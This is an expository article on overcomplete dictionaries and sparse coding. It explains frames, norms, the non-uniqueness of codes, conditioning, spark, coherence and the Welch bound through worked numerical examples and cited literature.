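# Overcomplete representations and sparse coding: what redundancy makes easier and what it makes harder

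## Dictionaries, codes and the meaning of overcomplete

Sparse coding describes a piece of data as a sum of a few building blocks, called atoms, chosen from a large stock called a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. Engineers use overcomplete dictionaries to compress and clean up sounds and pictures, and neuroscientists have used them to model the visual cortex. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use them in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite another network's internal signals as sums of a few atoms. In all these fields, the extra atoms make it possible to describe the same signal in many ways, so someone has to decide which description to look for and how to find it.

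### Signals, bases and codes

Here, a vector is a list of measurements in a fixed order. A grey image patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values. Sound produces longer lists. CD music has about 40,000 samples a second (Mallat, 2009, *Sparse Representations*), and *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) treats a quarter to a half second of speech as a vector of several thousand numbers. For a neural network, the list can be the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its units output for one input. The letter x stands for the signal and n for its dimension, the number of entries in it.

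A basis for signals of length n is a set of n vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Every such signal can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way. The simplest basis consists of n spikes, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, so the weights are the original measurements. The Fourier basis consists of sine and cosine waves that each extend across the whole signal. A wavelet basis consists of short waves of several widths at several positions.

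All of these can express anything, so the reason to prefer one over another is that it needs fewer weights to describe a signal well. In Mallat's example, an image has 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 numbers. Keeping only the largest sixteenth of its wavelet weights and setting the rest to zero gives a squared error of about 0.5% of the image's total energy (the sum of its squared values). Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that the JPEG-2000 image format exploits this. They add that no single basis is best for everything, since sinusoids suit music with strong harmonics and wavelets suit images with strong edges.

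Some signals mix two kinds of structure, such as a 256-sample recording that contains one steady tone and one click. In the spike basis, the click needs a single weight, but the tone needs nearly 256. In the Fourier basis, the tone needs one weight, but the click spreads over most of the sinusoids. With the two bases combined, two weights are enough. But the combined set has 512 building blocks for 256 dimensions, and a signal is no longer guaranteed to have a single description, because some blocks are sums of others. Mallat compares the gain to natural language, where a richer dictionary allows shorter and more precise sentences, but warns that choosing becomes harder.

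In symbols, let the atoms d₁, d₂, …, d_m be the columns of a table of numbers D, with n rows and m columns. Each atom has length one. A code z is a list of m weights, one per atom, and it fits the signal exactly when

x = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Chen and colleagues call a dictionary complete if it has n atoms, undercomplete if it has fewer and overcomplete if it has more. Here, the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary must also span the space, so that every signal has at least one code. A thousand copies of the same atom would not meet this condition. The ratio m/n measures overcompleteness. It is 2 for the tone-and-click dictionary but can be much higher. A wavelet packet dictionary, one of the designs Chen and colleagues use, has about n log₂ n atoms. For a signal of 8,192 numbers, that is about 106,000 atoms and a ratio of 13.

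### Measuring the size of a code

The support of a code is the set of atoms whose weights are not zero, and the sparsity k is the number of atoms in the support. Three measures of a code's size come up constantly:

- The L0 "norm" counts the nonzero weights: ‖z‖₀ = k.
- The L1 norm adds up the weights without their signs: ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_m|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary length: ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + … + z_m²).

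The ℓ0 "norm", which counts nonzero weights, is not a true norm, because doubling every weight leaves the count unchanged when a true norm would double. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, call the usage an abuse of terminology.

A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows how differently the measures behave. Let n = 2 and m = 3, with atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal d₃ = (0.707, 0.707). The signal is x = (3, 3). Here are three of its codes, all of which fit exactly:

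| Code z | Support | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | d₁, d₂ | 2 | 6.00 | 4.24 |
| (0, 0, 4.24) | d₃ | 1 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 2.12) | d₁, d₂, d₃ | 3 | 5.12 | 3.00 |

The second code is the sparsest, and here it also has the smallest L1 norm. The third has the smallest L2 norm of all the codes that fit, and it uses every atom in the dictionary. "The smallest code" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified. Much of the theory of sparse coding concerns when minimising a measure that is easy to minimise gives the same code as minimising the number of nonzero coefficients.

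In an overcomplete dictionary, the inner products of a signal with the atoms generally can't be used directly as a code. An inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, measures how much two vectors overlap. In a basis of perpendicular atoms of length one, such as the spikes, these overlaps are the weights that rebuild the signal. With the three atoms above, the overlaps are 3, 3 and 4.24, and using them as weights gives (6, 6), twice the signal, because the diagonal atom repeats what the other two already contribute. Chen and colleagues make this point by separating analysis, which measures overlaps, from synthesis, which builds the signal from weights.

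Exact zeros are rare in measured signals, as Bruckstein and colleagues note, so in practice people mostly look for codes with x ≈ Dz, where a few atoms account for nearly all of the signal.

By the plain count, a dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than n, the number of entries in the signal. But real signals often vary in fewer directions than they have entries, and overcompleteness can be measured against that smaller number instead. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, defined an overcomplete set as one with more members than the input has "meaningful dimensions". Their main experiment had 192 atoms for patches of 256 pixels, a ratio of 0.75, which is not overcomplete by the plain count. However, they had filtered the finest detail out of the images beforehand, which reduces the number of directions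 in which the patches vary. The ratio under their definition is therefore higher than 0.75, though how much higher depends on which dimensions count as "meaningful". Because experiments can differ in this way, their ratios may not be comparable. Unless a source specifies otherwise, n below is the number of entries.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of redundant systems came well before its use on signals. In *A class of nonharmonic Fourier series* (1952), Duffin and Schaeffer studied sums of waves whose frequencies are not evenly spaced. Daubechies (1997), in *From the Original Framer to Present-Day Time-Frequency and Time-Scale Frames*, recounts what they found. If the frequencies lie more densely than a basis needs, there are two fixed positive numbers A and B such that, for every signal x,

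A‖x‖₂² ≤ ⟨x, d₁⟩² + ⟨x, d₂⟩² + … ≤ B‖x‖₂²,

where ⟨x, d₁⟩ is the inner product of the signal with the first atom. Duffin and Schaeffer gave the name frame to any system with this property. The left-hand inequality guarantees that no signal slips past all the atoms unnoticed, and it lets one rebuild the signal from its overlaps by a stable procedure. For a finite list of atoms the condition comes down to spanning the space, so every overcomplete dictionary in the sense above is a frame. The three-atom dictionary has A = 1 and B = 2: the signal (3, 3) reaches the upper bound, and (3, −3), which the diagonal atom misses entirely, sits on the lower one.

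For about thirty years, frames were used only in that one area of analysis. Then, in the early 1980s, Grossmann, Morlet and Paul proved that one can recover a signal from its overlaps with wavelets of all widths and positions. A computer can use only a grid of widths and positions. Daubechies reports that this worked well for a range of grid spacings but failed spectacularly past certain thresholds. Grossmann wanted a theory that was discrete from the start, and found it in a textbook's account of Duffin and Schaeffer's frames.

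Frame theory explained how to handle redundancy, and Mallat and Zhang (1993) used redundancy to give themselves a choice of waveforms. The procedure in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* builds a signal from waveforms in a redundant dictionary, selecting those that match the signal's structure. Their example was a dictionary of Gabor functions, which are waves that swell and fade, each with its own pitch, timing and duration. These time-frequency atoms suit events like a spoken word, which has both a pitch and a place in time and would take hundreds of pure sinusoids to represent. Chen and colleagues credit Mallat and Zhang with the terms "dictionary" and "atom".

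Mairal and colleagues trace other roots of sparsity to statistics, where the task is to explain an outcome with a few variables out of many, and find that people in finance and geophysics also arrived at it independently. In nearly all the signal-processing work, experts designed the atoms in advance. Olshausen and Field instead learned the atoms from photographs of natural scenes, and the resulting set resembles the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. Their method rested on the conjecture that any natural image needs only a few descriptors from a large set. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case with more atoms than effective dimensions and its implications for the brain.

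A standing criticism of overcomplete representations is that one data point may have many possible representations. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, note this criticism and respond by assigning probabilities to the weights, with small weights more probable than large ones. This answers the criticism in principle, because it gives a rule for preferring one code to another, but it leaves open how hard it is to find the preferred code.

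### Three different searches

Finding a code is an inverse problem, which means inferring the cause of an observation when we know how causes produce observations. Recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one is another example. Blurring a photograph takes simple arithmetic, but different sharp photographs can produce the same blurred one. Likewise, computing the signal Dz from a code z takes only multiplication and addition, but finding z from a signal x has no unique answer in an overcomplete dictionary until we add another requirement. The type of search depends on that requirement and on whether the dictionary is already known.

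The least demanding search is to find any z with Dz = x, given x and D. Every code in the table above is a solution. To get a single answer, people often choose the code with the smallest L2 norm, which is always unique.

A more demanding search takes the same x and D and asks for the code with the fewest nonzero weights:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to Dz = x.

This problem, called sparse inference, differs in notation from the smallest-L2 problem by only one subscript, but Bruckstein and colleagues caution that the similarity is superficial. The main unknown is now the support, meaning which atoms to use, rather than the weights. It isn't obvious at first whether the best choice of atoms is unique or how to recognise it.

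Dictionary learning estimates the dictionary D from the data. Given many signals x₁, …, x_N, it looks for a dictionary D and a sparse code zᵢ for each signal such that xᵢ ≈ Dzᵢ. With patches of 256 pixels and a dictionary of 512 atoms, D alone has 131,072 unknown entries, and each patch adds a code of 512 weights. The usual approach starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere.

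The claim that overcompleteness makes a problem easier or harder has a definite meaning only once we specify what we are searching for. Suppose we add a 513th atom to the dictionary for image patches. If we want any code that fits the signal, we have one more weight to adjust. In sparse inference, the new atom is another candidate for the support, and it may match the signal perfectly or nearly duplicate an existing atom. In dictionary learning, it adds 256 numbers to estimate from the same photographs.

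## Why one signal has many representations, and why one is easy to find

The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with nonzero weights sums to zero. Adding any multiple of these weights to a code changes the code but not the signal it represents, so a signal with one exact code has infinitely many. This freedom also makes it easy to find an exact code when any of them will do.

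### The set of exact codes

Suppose z₀ is an exact code of x, so that Dz₀ = x, and v is a list of weights with Dv = 0. Then D(z₀ + v) = x + 0 = x, so z₀ + v is also an exact code. Conversely, if z is any exact code of x, then D(z − z₀) = x − x = 0, so z is z₀ plus a list that D sends to zero. The exact codes of x are therefore exactly the lists z₀ + v with Dv = 0.

The lists that D sends to zero make up its null space. A code has m weights, and matching the n entries of the signal puts n independent conditions on them. That leaves m − n directions in which the weights can move freely, so the exact codes form a flat set of dimension m − n. This set is a line if there is one spare atom and a plane if there are two. Chen and colleagues call it an affine subspace, meaning that it is flat but need not pass through the origin. It has 256 dimensions for 256-pixel patches and 512 atoms, and about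 98,000 for a signal of 8,192 numbers and a wavelet packet dictionary.

With one spare atom, the whole set fits in a short table. Let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the signal be x = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly twice the third atom. The list (−0.6, −0.8, 1) cancels out, because one unit of the third atom undoes 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second taken negatively. Starting from the code (1.2, 1.6, 0) and adding t copies of that list gives every exact code:

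z(t) = (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t).

| t | Code | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 3) | 3 | 4.4 | 3.16 |

The squared L2 norm is (2 − t)² + t², which is smallest at t = 1, so the least-L2 code is (0.6, 0.8, 1), which uses every atom. The L1 norm is 2.8 − 0.4t between t = 0 and t = 2 and rises on either side of that range, so its minimum is at t = 2. The least-L1 code is therefore (0, 0, 2), which uses only one atom.

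The difference comes from how each norm changes when weights are halved. The code at t = 1 is the average of the codes at t = 0 and t = 2, each of which reproduces the signal on its own. Halving a weight cuts its square to a quarter, so the two half-sized codes together have a smaller squared L2 norm than either full-sized code. Halving a weight only halves its contribution to the L1 norm, so averaging the codes just averages their L1 norms. The L1 norm is therefore smallest when the third atom is used alone, because it reproduces the signal with a weight of 2, while the other two need a total of 2.8.

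Larger dictionaries behave the same way. Chen and colleagues built a test signal from a single wavelet packet atom and found that its least-L2 code spread over many atoms. They note that any atom that overlaps the signal usually gets a nonzero weight. They also point out that the least-L2 code loses resolution, smearing a true code that is one sharp spike. In the example above, the third atom's true weight of 2 becomes 1, and the rest spreads to the two neighbouring atoms.

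Most exact codes can't be the sparsest. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) explains that the atoms in a sparsest code must be linearly independent, since otherwise one could remove an atom and get a sparser code. If the atoms are dependent, some combination of them cancels to zero, and adding a suitable multiple of it to the code brings a weight to zero without changing the signal. The table shows this as t goes from 1 to 0. A sparsest code therefore has at most n atoms, and each independent set of atoms gives at most one candidate. The sparsest code can thus be found by searching a finite list, although the list can be enormous.

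### Finding a code that fits

If we only want an exact fit, there is a formula. The least-L2 code is

z = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x,

where Dᵀx is the list of overlaps between the signal and the atoms. The matrix DDᵀ has n rows and n columns, however many atoms there are. For the three atoms above, DDᵀ doubles any vector that lies along the third atom. The signal does lie along it, so (DDᵀ)⁻¹x is just x/2 = (0.6, 0.8). The overlaps of (0.6, 0.8) with the three atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which is the least-L2 code from the table.

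The formula becomes simpler still for a tight frame, meaning a frame whose two bounds A and B are equal. Every direction then gets the same total squared overlap from the atoms. When the atoms have length one, that common value has to be m/n, so DDᵀ is m/n times the identity matrix and the least-L2 code is

z = (n/m)Dᵀx.

With a tight frame, one multiplication gives an exact code, with no system of equations to solve. For example, the atoms (0, 1), (0.866, −0.5) and (−0.866, −0.5) are 120 degrees apart in the plane and form a tight frame with m/n = 1.5. The signal (1.2, 1.6) overlaps them by 1.60, 0.24 and −1.84. Dividing these overlaps by 1.5 gives the weights 1.07, 0.16 and −1.23, and the atoms multiplied by these weights add up to (1.2, 1.6).

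The tone-and-click dictionary, made of spikes and sinusoids, is also tight. It combines two orthonormal bases, so weighting each element by half its overlap with the signal reproduces the signal, with half coming from the spikes and half from the sinusoids. Chen and colleagues show that the standard wavelet packet dictionary is tight too, with a bound of log₂ n. A fast algorithm computes all the overlaps for this dictionary in time proportional to n log n. For an arbitrary dictionary of the same size, computing them would take about 870 million steps when n = 8,192.

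Most dictionaries aren't tight, and for large ones people often improve a code by gradient descent instead of inverting a matrix. Start from zero weights, compute the residual e = x − Dz (the part of the signal still missing), and add a small multiple of its overlaps with the atoms to the weights:

z ← z + ηDᵀe.

Each step changes the residual to e − ηDDᵀe. Along a direction that DDᵀ stretches by a factor λ, which lies between A and B, this multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ. The step size η has to be small enough that the residual doesn't overshoot and grow along the most stretched direction, but a small η makes progress slow along the least stretched one. The larger the condition number κ = B/A, the more these two requirements conflict. With the best step size, η = 2/(A + B), each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the residual by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so for large κ the number of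 steps needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to κ.

For random dictionaries, there are good predictions of κ. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, a survey by Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), explains that in high dimensions a matrix with independent random entries of variance one stretches vectors by factors between about √m − √n and √m + √n. Squaring both and taking the ratio gives

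κ ≈ ((√r + 1)/(√r − 1))², with r = m/n.

*Phase transitions in the condition number distribution of Gaussian random matrices* (2014) derives the same expression for the average κ of large Gaussian matrices, and finds that larger values become exponentially rare as n grows. For 8,192 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the expression gives 34, and a bound in Rudelson and Vershynin's survey puts the probability that κ exceeds 50 below one in a thousand.

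The next table shows how much computation these condition numbers imply. The third column gives the number of steps that guarantees a residual of at most 0.1% of the signal's length. Each step takes more computation when there are more atoms, so the last column multiplies the number of steps by m/n.

| m/n | κ | Steps | Steps × m/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,760 | 6,086 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 34 | 118 | 236 |
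| 4 | 9 | 31 | 124 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 15 | 120 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 10 | 160 |

Raising the ratio of atoms to dimensions from 1.1 to 2 cuts the work by a factor of almost 30. When there are barely more atoms than dimensions, there is usually a direction that the atoms barely cover, and descent along it is very slow. Adding random atoms makes the coverage more even. *Quantized Overcomplete Expansions* (Goyal, Vetterli and Thao, 1998) proved that dictionaries of random unit-length atoms approach tight frames as the redundancy grows. Past a ratio of about 8, however, the extra work per step outweighs the reduction in steps.

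These figures are for random atoms, and extra atoms don't always improve conditioning. The two spikes in the plane have κ = 1, the best possible value, and adding the atom (0.6, 0.8) raises it to 2. An added atom never reduces the total squared overlap in any direction, so it improves conditioning if it points where that total was small and worsens it if it points where the total was already large. A perpendicular basis is therefore as easy to fit with as any overcomplete dictionary, and redundancy helps only in comparison with a basis whose atoms are badly spread.

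Gradient descent starting from zero weights also ends at a particular code, the one with the smallest L2 norm. Every step adds a vector of the form Dᵀe, which is perpendicular to the null space of D, so the weights can only reach the point of the flat set nearest the origin. The easiest code to find therefore usually uses nearly every atom.

### More supports to choose from

Redundancy also increases the number of ways to choose a few atoms. A dictionary of m atoms has "m choose k" possible supports of size k:

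m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1) / k!

With k = 10, a dictionary of 768 atoms has about 2 × 10²² supports, and one of 4,096 atoms has about 4 × 10²⁹. The larger dictionary has a little over five times as many atoms but about 20 million times as many supports. If it contains the smaller one, its best ten-atom approximation of a signal is at least as good, and the extra supports give many more chances of a better one.

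Each support covers very little, though, because the signals that its k atoms can build exactly form a flat k-dimensional set inside an n-dimensional space, and that set has zero volume when k is smaller than n. In practice, the more useful measure is how many signals lie close to one of these sets. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this in the plane with k = 1, where each atom covers one line through the origin. With three evenly spaced lines, a signal can be up to 30 degrees from the nearest one, and the error of the best one-atom approximation can reach 50% of the signal's length. With 100 evenly spaced lines, the largest angle is 0.9 degrees and the largest error is 1.6%, so nearly every signal is approximately sparse even though the lines still have no area.

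In high dimensions, the same effect needs far more atoms. Fletcher and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for a signal with no structure, one whose n entries are independent Gaussian noise. Let J be the number of supports. Whatever the dictionary, the average squared error of the best k-atom approximation, as a share of the signal's average energy, is at least

J^(−2/(n−k)) · (k/n)^(k/(n−k)) · (1 − k/n).

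For n = 768 and k = 10, this limit is 81% with 768 atoms and 78% with 4,096. So even 20 million times as many supports may hardly improve the approximation of pure noise, because the limit depends on J only through its 379th root. Real signals can do much better when the atoms match their structure. The recording of a tone and a click needs only two atoms because the dictionary contains both shapes, not because it has many supports. More supports make good sparse approximations more plentiful, but the size of the gain depends on which atoms they contain.

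*Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) shows that, roughly speaking, every signal has a good sparse approximation if the dictionary's size grows exponentially with the signal's dimension n, no matter how small the rate of growth. It also shows that a method similar to matching pursuit, which picks the best atom at each stage, comes as close to the signal as any method can in the limit of large n.

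A dictionary large enough to give every signal a sparse code is not always an advantage. People often use sparsity to tell plausible signals from implausible ones, for instance when removing noise. *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation* (2018) points out that for this purpose only a small set of signals should have sparse codes. If every signal has one, sparsity can't be used to tell a photograph from static.

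Fletcher and colleagues used a small simulation to test how noise level and dictionary size affect denoising. They took signals of four numbers, each signal a multiple of one atom, added Gaussian noise, and replaced the noisy signal with its best one-atom approximation. When the noise was weak, this removed three quarters of the noise energy, because the method found the right atom and discarded the noise in the other three dimensions. When the noise was strong, the method often chose the wrong atom. Larger dictionaries failed at lower noise levels because they were more likely to contain an atom that happened to fit the noise. At some noise levels, the denoised signal was further from the original than the noisy one had been.

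### Noise, lost weights and evenly spread codes

Noise in the signal is a different problem from noise in the coefficients, the numbers that a system stores or transmits to describe the signal. Redundancy helps against noise in the coefficients. Suppose a system stores all m overlaps of a signal with the atoms of a tight frame, and each overlap picks up independent noise of variance σ². The true overlaps lie in an n-dimensional subspace, while the noise spreads over all m dimensions. Rebuilding the signal with the factor n/m discards the noise outside that subspace. Goyal and colleagues show that this leaves an average squared error of σ²n/m in each entry of the signal, so doubling the number of atoms halves the error.

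Rounding errors allow a better result. Rounding each overlap to the nearest step on a scale confines the signal to a slab between two parallel planes. The signal must lie in all m slabs, and Goyal and colleagues call an estimate consistent if it does too. They find one by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. In their simulations, doubling the redundancy cut the squared error of consistent estimates to about a quarter, compared with a half for simple averaging. They proved this faster rate for one family of frames, which models a signal sampled more often than necessary, and conjectured it for frames in general.

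Redundancy also helps when an overlap is lost. With the three atoms at 120 degrees, any two overlaps determine the signal, so a system that loses one can recover it exactly from the other two. In a basis, losing a coefficient means losing the part of the signal it represented.

Brains may use redundancy like this, since individual neurons are noisy and the visual cortex has many more neurons than the fibres that feed it. Doi and Lewicki, in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images* (2004), trained a model to test the idea. It turns an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels into a list of coefficients, adds noise to each and rebuilds the patch, and the training rewards both accuracy and sparse coefficients. The patches vary in 63 directions once their average brightness is gone. With noise at 80% of the variance of each coefficient, the squared error, as a share of the variance in the images, fell steadily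 as the authors gave the model more units:

| Units | Ratio to the 63 dimensions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 126 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 252 | 4 | 9.7% |
| 504 | 8 | 6.2% |

Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent features and assumes noiseless coefficients, had an error of 82.7% under the same noise. So most of the improvement over that method came from training the 63 units to compensate for noise, before any units were added. Those 63 units mainly represented the coarse features that account for most of the variance in images, and the extra units then let the model represent finer detail. With 10% noise, 63 units had an error of 6.5%, so eight times as many units roughly made up for eight times as much noise.

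The model had to give up some sparsity to achieve this. In a two-dimensional test with heavy noise, Doi and Lewicki found that two units became almost copies of each other. The same conflict appears in the example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the third weight of the sparse code (0, 0, 2) is lost, the whole signal is lost. Losing any one weight of (0.6, 0.8, 1) causes an error of at most half the signal's length. The largest weight is as small as possible at t = 0.89, where the code is about (0.67, 0.89, 0.89) and losing one weight causes an error of at most 44% of the signal's length.

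Lyubarskii and Vershynin, in *Uncertainty principles and vector quantization*, take this evenness as far as it will go. They scale the atoms of a tight frame so that the overlaps themselves rebuild the signal, without the factor n/m. Under that scaling, the largest weight in any exact code is at least ‖x‖₂/√m, which is the size the weights would have if they all shared equally. A Kashin representation, named after a mathematician whose theorem implies that such codes exist, keeps every weight within a constant factor K of that:

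|zᵢ| ≤ K‖x‖₂/√m for every i.

Ordinary overlaps can be much more uneven. If a signal lies along one of 512 equally long atoms in 256 dimensions, its overlap with that atom is 16 times what it would be if its overlaps with all the atoms were equal in size.

Their method for evening out the weights starts from the overlaps and reduces any above a ceiling to that ceiling. The reduced weights no longer rebuild the signal exactly, so the method computes the residual, which is the part still missing. It then takes the residual's overlaps, caps them at a lower ceiling and adds them to the code, repeating this until the residual is almost zero. For the residual to shrink by a fixed factor each round, the frame must satisfy what Lyubarskii and Vershynin call an uncertainty principle, under which no weighted sum of a small group of atoms is nearly as long as the list of its weights. Each cut affects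 only a small group because the squares of the overlaps add up to the squared length of the signal, so few overlaps can be large at once. The number of rounds needed for an exact code grows only with the logarithm of m.

If a fault arbitrarily damages a fraction δ of the weights, the error in a signal of length one is at most 2K√δ, provided the decoder cuts off any weight above the known limit. For δ = 1%, that is 0.2K. This protection is available at any ratio m/n above 1, whereas averaging needs ever more atoms to keep reducing the error. But K grows as the ratio approaches 1, and not every frame qualifies. A basis repeated several times is tight but does not qualify, because an atom's weight can be spread only over copies of that atom. Random frames satisfy the condition with high probability, but Lyubarskii and Vershynin knew of no explicit construction.

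### Choosing one code with a prior

To meet the criticism that redundant codes are ambiguous, Lewicki and Sejnowski use a prior, P(z), which states how probable each code is before anyone sees the signal. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability of the signal given the code, and the preferred code is the one that maximises

P(z) · P(x | D, z).

Without noise, the second factor rules out every code that doesn't fit, so the chosen code is the point of the flat set where P(z) is largest. A Gaussian prior makes P(z) proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂²/2s²), where s sets the typical size of the weights, so the most probable code has the smallest L2 norm. A Laplacian prior makes P(z) proportional to exp(−θ‖z‖₁), where a larger θ penalises weights more heavily, so the most probable code has the smallest L1 norm. In the example, the most probable code is (0.6, 0.8, 1) under the Gaussian prior and (0,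 0, 2) under the Laplacian prior.

Lewicki and Sejnowski compared Gaussian and Laplacian priors on a 64-sample stretch of speech, using a Fourier dictionary with 128 atoms. The Gaussian prior needed many more large weights than the Laplacian. They note that the most probable code under the Laplacian prior has at most n nonzero weights, so the prior in effect selects a basis suited to the signal.

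Codes are less convenient to compute under the Laplacian prior than under the Gaussian prior. Under the Gaussian prior, one fixed matrix turns every signal into its code, so the code of a sum is the sum of the codes. Under the Laplacian prior, codes don't always add this way. With the same three atoms, the signal (0.6, 0) has the code (0.6, 0, 0), and (0, 0.8) has the code (0, 0.8, 0). Their sum, (0.6, 0.8), is the third atom, and its code is (0, 0, 1). No single matrix can produce all three codes, so each signal needs a separate optimisation.

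The selected code is only as good as the prior. Both of the selected codes fit the one signal perfectly, so it takes a large collection of signals to settle which prior is right. Lewicki and Sejnowski show a cloud of points in the plane that stretches along three axes. A basis has only two vectors and can follow only two of the axes, while three atoms can follow all of them. Their *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000) argues that this closer match to the distribution of the data can also make coding more efficient. On this view, accepting ambiguity in the individual code allows a better model of the whole collection, and different priors and dictionaries can be compared by how probable they make the data.

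Even with the right prior, the selected code may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives. For θ = 1, the code (0.6, 0.8, 1) has an L1 norm 0.4 larger than that of (0, 0, 2), so its probability density is exp(−0.4), or 67%, of the density of (0, 0, 2). A Laplacian prior can also produce ties. If a dictionary contains the same atom twice, splitting a weight of 2 between the copies as 2 and 0 or as 1 and 1 gives the same L1 norm, so the prior makes every such split equally probable. If the two atoms are nearly identical, one code is slightly more probable than the others, and a little noise in the signal can change which code is selected.

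## When the sparsest representation is unique

Choosing the code with the fewest atoms gives a unique answer only if no other code for the same signal uses as few. Duplicate atoms rule out uniqueness. For other dictionaries, an exact test uses the smallest number of atoms that can cancel each other out.

### The spark of a dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad introduced the term in 2003 and used it to prove that if spark(D) is greater than 2k, no signal has two different codes with k or fewer nonzero weights.

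To prove this, suppose x has two different such codes, z and z′. Both reproduce x exactly, so D sends z − z′ to zero. This difference is nonzero and has at most 2k nonzero weights, at most k from each code. So some set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption about the spark.

The converse holds too. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, point out that if a weighted sum of a few atoms is zero, moving some of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for the same signal. If the sum has 2k or fewer atoms, splitting them evenly leaves at most k on each side. The condition spark(D) > 2k is therefore both necessary and sufficient for every k-atom code to be unique.

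The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have spark 3, because no two of them lie on the same line but all three together are linearly dependent. One-atom codes are therefore unique, and (0, 0, 2) is the only one-atom code of the signal (1.2, 1.6). A signal that needs two atoms has more than one sparsest code. For example, (1, 1) lies along none of the atoms, and each pair of atoms gives it a different code, so (1, 1, 0), (0.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, −0.33, 1.67) are equally sparse.

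The same proof also shows how to recognise the sparsest code. The numbers of nonzero weights in any two different exact codes must add up to at least the spark. If the spark is 101 and someone finds an exact code with 30 atoms, every other exact code has at least 71, so the 30-atom code is the sparsest. Bruckstein and colleagues find this surprising, because in most problems of this kind one can check only that no small change improves a solution.

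The spark can't exceed n + 1, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent. Random atoms reach this limit with probability 1. A set of n random atoms is dependent only if one atom lies in the span of the others, and that span has zero volume. With n = 768, a dictionary of random atoms therefore has unique codes up to k = 384, whether it has 769 atoms or a million.

Designed dictionaries can have a much smaller spark than random ones. The tone-and-click dictionary, for example, can consist of 256 spikes and 256 complex sinusoids. A train of 16 equal spikes, spaced 16 samples apart, is also a sum of 16 equal sinusoids, so this signal has two 16-atom codes and the spark is at most 32. A random dictionary of the same size has spark 257.

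### Coherence and the Welch bound

Knowing the spark would settle the question, but Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that computing it is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every dictionary would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof turns the search for a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other into a search for a small dependent set of atoms.

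Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms,

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over i ≠ j,

and finding it for 4,096 atoms takes about 8.4 million inner products. It also gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose p atoms cancel to zero with weights w₁, …, w_p, and w₁ is the largest in size. Taking the inner product of the sum with d₁ gives

w₁ = −(w₂⟨d₁, d₂⟩ + … + w_p⟨d₁, d_p⟩).

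The right-hand side is at most (p − 1)μ|w₁| in size, so (p − 1)μ is at least 1. Hence spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ, and a code is the unique sparsest one whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For the three-atom example, μ is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 1.125, which again covers one-atom codes. For the spikes and sinusoids, μ is 1/16, so the condition covers codes with up to 8 atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues give a sharper condition for a pair of orthonormal bases, k < 1/μ, which covers codes with up to 15 atoms. The click train shows that this limit can't be raised. *Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* extended the earlier results for pairs of bases to redundant dictionaries in general.

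There is a limit to how small μ can be when m exceeds n. For atoms of length one, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs, including each atom with itself, add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of DDᵀ. This matrix has n eigenvalues that add up to m, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The m pairs of an atom with itself contribute m, which leaves at least m²/n − m for the other m(m − 1) pairs. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so

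μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which is √(3,328 / 3,144,960) = 0.0325 for n = 768 and m = 4,096. So even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only when k is below ½(1 + 30.7) = 15.9, or up to k = 15.

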